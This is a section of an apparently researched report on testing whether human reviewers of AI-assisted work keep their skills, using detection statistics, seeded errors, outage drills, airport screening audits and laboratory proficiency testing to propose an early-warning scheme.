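The table shows how far reviewers' performance would have to fall between two equally hard tests for the difference to be statistically significant. Reviewers are assumed to find 50% of the errors on the first test and to have a false-alarm rate of 5% on both.

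| Calculated from the standard formula for d′ | Standard error of d′ | Smallest significant fall in errors found |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 100 faulty and 100 sound cases | 0.25 | From 50% to about 25% |
| One reviewer, 100 faulty and 400 sound cases | 0.16 | From 50% to about 32% |
| Average of ten reviewers, 100 faulty and 100 sound cases each | 0.08 | From 50% to about 41% |

These tests would still miss a real decline of exactly this size about half of the time. In Gan and Gan's main example, trained skill fades by 15% per period without practice. That would lower the share of errors found from 50% to about 45%, a drop that none of these tests could reliably detect.

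Repeating the test helps. If the ten reviewers took it every quarter for two years, the firm could compare the average of the first four rounds with that of the last four, and a fall to about 46% would be significant. But at ten minutes a case, 200 cases take each reviewer 33 hours. The firm could save time by giving each reviewer 20 cases and measuring only the team's average, though this is no more precise than fully testing one person.

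### Seeded errors, AI-free cases and outage drills

Firms can also test people during ordinary work. One way is to use *seeded errors*, as software developers do when they put faults into a program to see whether their tests catch them.

Seeded errors can also help estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. In the earlier hypothetical example, reviewers found 6 errors in 1,000 items, and the firm could not tell whether they had missed 14 or almost none. If the firm plants 50 errors and the reviewers find 15, they catch about 30%, so the items probably contained about 20 real errors. If they find 45, there were probably about 7. The estimate is rough because finding 15 out of 50 is consistent with a true catch rate of 19% to 44%. It also assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

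To test reviewers with seeded errors, someone has to invent convincing errors and remove them all before the work reaches a customer. The test also can't show whether reviewers would catch kinds of mistakes nobody thought to plant. If reviewers have AI during the test, it measures their performance with AI, so the firm needs a separate test without it.

A firm could also pick some cases at random for people to handle without AI. Random selection avoids a weakness of the Polish colonoscopy study, in which different kinds of patients might have come on AI days. Handling these cases also keeps people in practice. If a firm with 1,000 cases a month handled 5% of them this way and each took an extra half hour, it would spend an extra 25 hours a month.

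But if 2% of items contain an error, those 50 cases will contain about one, which is far too few to measure how often reviewers catch errors, so the firm would have to plant more errors. It could protect customers by having the AI check each item after the reviewer gives a verdict, although reviewers who know about this check may be less careful.

In an unannounced outage drill, the firm turns the AI off for everyone, perhaps for a day. This can show how quickly work piles up, whether anyone knows who should take over, and whether the backup depends on the same supplier. The drill also disrupts service to customers, so a hospital should start with work that can wait. Staff can put off hard cases until the AI returns, so a short drill may make them look better prepared than they are. Gan and Gan ask whether an organisation could meet its target for the whole time until help arrives. Few firms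 could switch off their AI for months to test this, so most would have to combine a short drill with an estimate of how fast skill fades.

### Following people over time

To estimate how fast skill fades, a firm has to test the same people repeatedly, with new cases each time. It also has to record how much each person practises, or it could mistake the benefit of practice for slow forgetting.

Luck also distorts the estimate, because people who did unusually well on the first test will tend to do worse on the second even if they have lost no skill. Gan and Gan's remedy is to score each test in two halves and use one half to correct for luck in the other. The firm will still know little about people who leave between tests, and they may be its most skilled reviewers.

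Recording each practitioner's results from ordinary work in a registry is cheaper than giving them tests. Norway's endoscopy registry, which supplied the data for the trial by Pedersen and colleagues, stores results under an anonymous number for each doctor. One experienced doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 78 of 216 patients (36.1%) before using AI and in 74 of 260 (28.5%) after giving it up, but the fall could be due to chance. The researchers calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies in each phase to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%, and no doctor did even half that many in one phase.

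A registry also needs a reliable result to record, which is often missing for work such as reviewing contracts.

### Testing the checker

The firm should also give the test cases to the AI alone. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, the reviewers have a d′ of 1.645 without the AI, and the AI has a d′ of 2.5. If their evidence is independent, the squares of these values add, so together they should reach a d′ of 2.99 and find 91% of the errors.

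If the reviewers and the AI together reach only 2.5, they find 80%, and the reviewers are adding nothing to the AI. The reviewers may be accepting whatever the AI concludes or relying on the same evidence. Part of the shortfall could also be because the AI reports only "pass" or "fail", which gives reviewers less information than a detailed score.

Repeating the AI's test on new cases from current work can reveal a silent failure before an outage or a customer's complaint does. Once the cases exist, the test takes little of the reviewers' time, so the firm could repeat it after every software update. The test will miss a failure that affects only errors the test set doesn't include.

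### Fictitious threats in airport screening

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees screening at about 440 US airports, has tested its officers with planted threats for many years. According to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, TSA's X-ray machines can add images of guns or explosives to scans of real bags. Officers who miss too many of these images in a month must take remedial training. The images also give officers practice at recognising threats they rarely see.

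A similar test could work for documents. A contract-review program could insert a harmful clause, record whether the lawyer flagged it, and then remove it immediately so it never reached the client.

But TSA struggled to keep its system running. Nearly 14% of airports sent no results to the national database in fiscal year 2013. TSA had turned the images off for long periods on some new X-ray machines because of incompatible software, and it had no process for checking that every airport reported. It also didn't look for national trends in the results it received. GAO recommended that TSA make sure airports submit complete data. The detection rates are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the images have improved officers' skills.

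Officers must also pass a yearly proficiency test to keep their jobs. TSA officials said first-attempt pass rates dipped in 2010 because TSA's own staff took over the marking from a contractor and were less flexible. Pass rates rose again in 2015, when TSA allowed practice runs and spread the test over the year. Neither the dip nor the rise necessarily reflects a change in skill, so a firm that wants to track skill should keep the difficulty and marking of its tests the same.

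### Undercover tests and how people gamed them

TSA also sends undercover testers through checkpoints with fake weapons and bombs. Local staff used to run many of these tests at their own airports. In 2015 a contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, and officers did worse than they had in the tests run by local staff.

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) examined about 15,600 later tests. In three consecutive six-month periods, testers from headquarters recorded lower detection rates at checkpoints than local testers did, and the gap exceeded TSA's limit. The gap for checked baggage was within the limit.

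Officers could often tell when a local test was under way. At one airport, the official in charge of testing routinely stood at the checkpoint. At another, an officer said colleagues recognised the bag because staff used the same one for every test. Airports also had trouble finding testers the officers didn't know. TSA's inspectors avoid these problems by telling the agency's top official at the airport only just before they start, testing several checkpoints at once, and leaving after the first round because word spreads.

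Staff at San Francisco airport deliberately cheated on undercover screening tests. A former employee of the private screening company reported that checkpoint managers were being warned when testers came (AviationPros, *Airport Screeners Alerted to Inspectors*). TSA asked the inspector general of its parent department, Homeland Security, to investigate, which led to the *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006). Staff had followed the testers on surveillance cameras and radioed their descriptions to the checkpoints, compromising nearly a year of tests (The Jerusalem Post, *US airport officials cheated on screening tests*).

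It can be unclear who is to blame when a covert test is compromised. DHS Office of Inspector General (2009) investigated a TSA email titled "Notice of Possible Security Test" and faulted TSA officials for compromising a covert test. According to Defense Daily, TSA's head, Kip Hawley, had said that airport police spread the warning and that the officer who forwarded it did not know what was really going on.

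An AI-free test in an office would be even easier to cheat on. An accountant could enter the test case into a chatbot on a phone. People in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies similarly used AI despite instructions not to. Whoever runs the test would need to supervise it, or hide the test cases in ordinary work on a system without AI.

### What happened after bad results

In 2015, undercover investigators got fake weapons or explosives past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, officials told ABC News (*Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures*). The tests also covered the scanning software, as the inspector general explained in Roth (2016), so the result does not show that officers' skills failed 67 times.

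The result did not surprise TSA, whose own tests had shown similar failures, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. TSA gave about 98% of its screening staff an extra eight-hour course that year. It also began sending new officers to a central academy, at a cost of about $53 million by March 2018, according to GAO. Yet the inspector general found more deficiencies in 2017, and DHS Office of Inspector General (2019) called the problems persistent. The scores are classified, so the public can't tell whether the training helped.

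Some warnings went unresolved. By September 2018, TSA's inspectors had submitted nine weaknesses to a process for fixing them, and TSA had not formally resolved any. Just deciding which office was responsible took up to seven months in some cases. More recently, the authorities had not responded to another classified audit of checkpoints after five months, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. A test therefore needs a response agreed on in advance and someone with the authority to carry it out.

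### Proficiency testing in clinical laboratories

In the United States, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 require clinical laboratories that do more than the simplest tests to take part in proficiency testing, in which an approved outside organisation sends them samples to analyse. For most of the substances covered, a laboratory receives five samples three times a year and must get at least four right each time. A laboratory that repeatedly fails for a substance may have to stop testing for it.

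Each round has only five samples, but repeating the test partly makes up for the small number. A laboratory that was right only half the time would pass one round by luck about 19% of the time, but would pass all three rounds in a year less than 1% of the time.

The rules also forbid the obvious ways to cheat. Laboratories must treat the samples like those of patients, and may not compare answers with each other before the deadline or send the samples elsewhere. A laboratory that deliberately sends them out can lose its certificate. But staff usually know which samples are tests and can take more care with them, so a pass may reflect better work than the laboratory does on an ordinary day.

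A professional body could run a similar scheme for accountants by sending every firm the same sets of books, some with errors. Staff would have to examine them without AI, whereas most laboratory tests let people use their normal equipment. If most firms missed the same error, the profession would learn about a shared weakness that no firm could discover by itself.

### Why a firm may prefer not to know

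A manager can avoid a bad result by never running a test. Schneier (2015) recounts in *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints* that TSA's acting head was moved to another job within days of the news about the 67 failed tests.

A firm could have other reasons to avoid testing. If a test shows that its reviewers miss half of all errors, a customer harmed by a missed error may use the result against the firm in court. The firm may also have to slow down work or pay for training, while a competitor that tests nobody can go on promising the same quality at a lower price. These incentives are strongest where workers have already lost the most ability.

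TSA's partial remedy, from 2018, was to judge regional directors and heads of airport security in part on whether their local test results were close to those of headquarters. This rewards accurate scores, even low ones, though they could also meet the target by cheating on both tests. According to TSA officials, the gap generally narrowed in the first half of that fiscal year but was still above the limit.

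### Who could run the tests

The airport results are a good reason to let outsiders run at least some of the tests. Several kinds of organisation could do this, but each has limited powers.

| Who | What they could require | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Professional bodies | An unaided test before a member renews a licence | No power over unlicensed workers, including most programmers |
| Auditors | Evidence that a client's human checks work before relying on them | The client pays them, and they may have lost the same skills |
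| Insurers | Test results as a condition of cover or of a lower premium | Firms can switch to a less demanding insurer |
| Regulators | Regular tests, access to the records, and restrictions on firms that fail | They need a legal mandate and staff who can judge the tests |
| National statistics offices | Answers to surveys, where the law makes them compulsory | They can't order a firm to improve, and a questionnaire can't measure skill |

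Professional bodies are best placed to write the test cases because they can draw on experts from many firms. Regulators could then make the test compulsory where errors threaten lives or essential services. Insurers might act sooner, since they lose money when their customers make mistakes, but they would first need evidence that low scores predict claims.

Besides sending questionnaires, a statistics office could pay a random sample of accountants or programmers to take the same kind of unaided test each year. It could publish separate results for heavy AI users and for others, because a single average can hide very different situations, as Lambiotte's model shows. Keeping individual scores confidential would give people less reason to cheat, though those who feared a poor score might still refuse to take part.

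### An early-warning scheme

A firm could combine these tests to detect the loss while there is still time to rebuild skill. It would need to track more than one measure, because different problems call for different responses.

| What to track | What a bad result would suggest | What has been tried |
|---|---|---|
| Team's d′ without AI, for each critical kind of error | Lost skill or less effort | Researchers have tested people without AI, but routine testing in offices is a proposal |
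| Team's d′ with AI, compared with the AI's alone | Automation bias or shared blind spots | Proposed by Gan and Gan |
| AI's d′ on new cases | A silent failure | Proposed by Gan and Gan as a regular check |
| Cases each person handles without AI | Too little practice | Pilots and reactor operators already record practice |
| Number of trainees and their time to competence | A slow recovery | Employers have such records, but using them to set an alarm is a proposal |
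| Gap between the firm's own tests and outsiders' | Leaks, easy tests or cheating | TSA has used this since 2017 |

The longer retraining takes, the earlier the warning must come. The reserve rule described earlier sets the level of skill a team needs when an outage begins. The warning threshold must be higher than that level, because skill can keep fading until the next test.

Suppose a team has to find at least half of the errors throughout an outage, with a 5% false-alarm rate. It loses 2% of its trained skill a month and takes a test every three months.

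| Time until retraining helps | Errors the team must be able to find when the outage begins | Alarm if it finds fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 53% | 55% |
| 12 months | 57% | 59% |
| 36 months | 74% | 76% |

A team that needs three years to train a reviewer should therefore act while it still finds three-quarters of the errors, even though its target is to find only half. Testing monthly instead of quarterly would lower the alarm level slightly, and shortening the training would lower it much more.

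These levels assume that the test is exact. With a 12-month retraining time and ten reviewers who each take the 200-case test, the firm would have to act at about 64% instead of 59% to be 95% sure that the team was still above the alarm level. If it tested only one reviewer, it would have to act at about 74%. Testing fewer reviewers costs less at first, but it can become expensive because the firm would respond to many declines that have not happened.

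Retraining that starts when the alarm sounds will not help for months, and skill may fall below the reserve in the meantime. The firm therefore needs other protection until then, starting with the cheapest:

- *Escalate more cases.* Reviewers with a d′ of 1.645 find 50% of the errors if they wrongly flag 5% of sound work, but 79% if they wrongly flag 20%. A more senior colleague or an outside expert then has to look at about four times as many sound items.
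- *Slow down decisions.* A second reviewer can examine important items independently, or the firm can delay those that can wait.
- *Require supervised practice.* People who fall below the standard check work by hand under supervision until they pass a new test.
- *Suspend use.* If nobody can reliably check a kind of work, the firm stops using AI for it or stops doing the work.

The right response also depends on which test result raised the concern. If people do well without the AI but miss its mistakes when using it, more practice without it may not help, and the firm could try asking for their judgment before showing them the AI's. If the AI fails its own test, the firm should immediately stop relying on it to catch that kind of error and treat the failure as an outage.

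Supervised practice has the longest track record. Reactor operators must complete it after a lapse, and TSA officers who fail an undercover test must take remedial training before they return to screening. The alarm levels are untested because they depend on how quickly people who check AI's work lose their skills, which nobody has measured.
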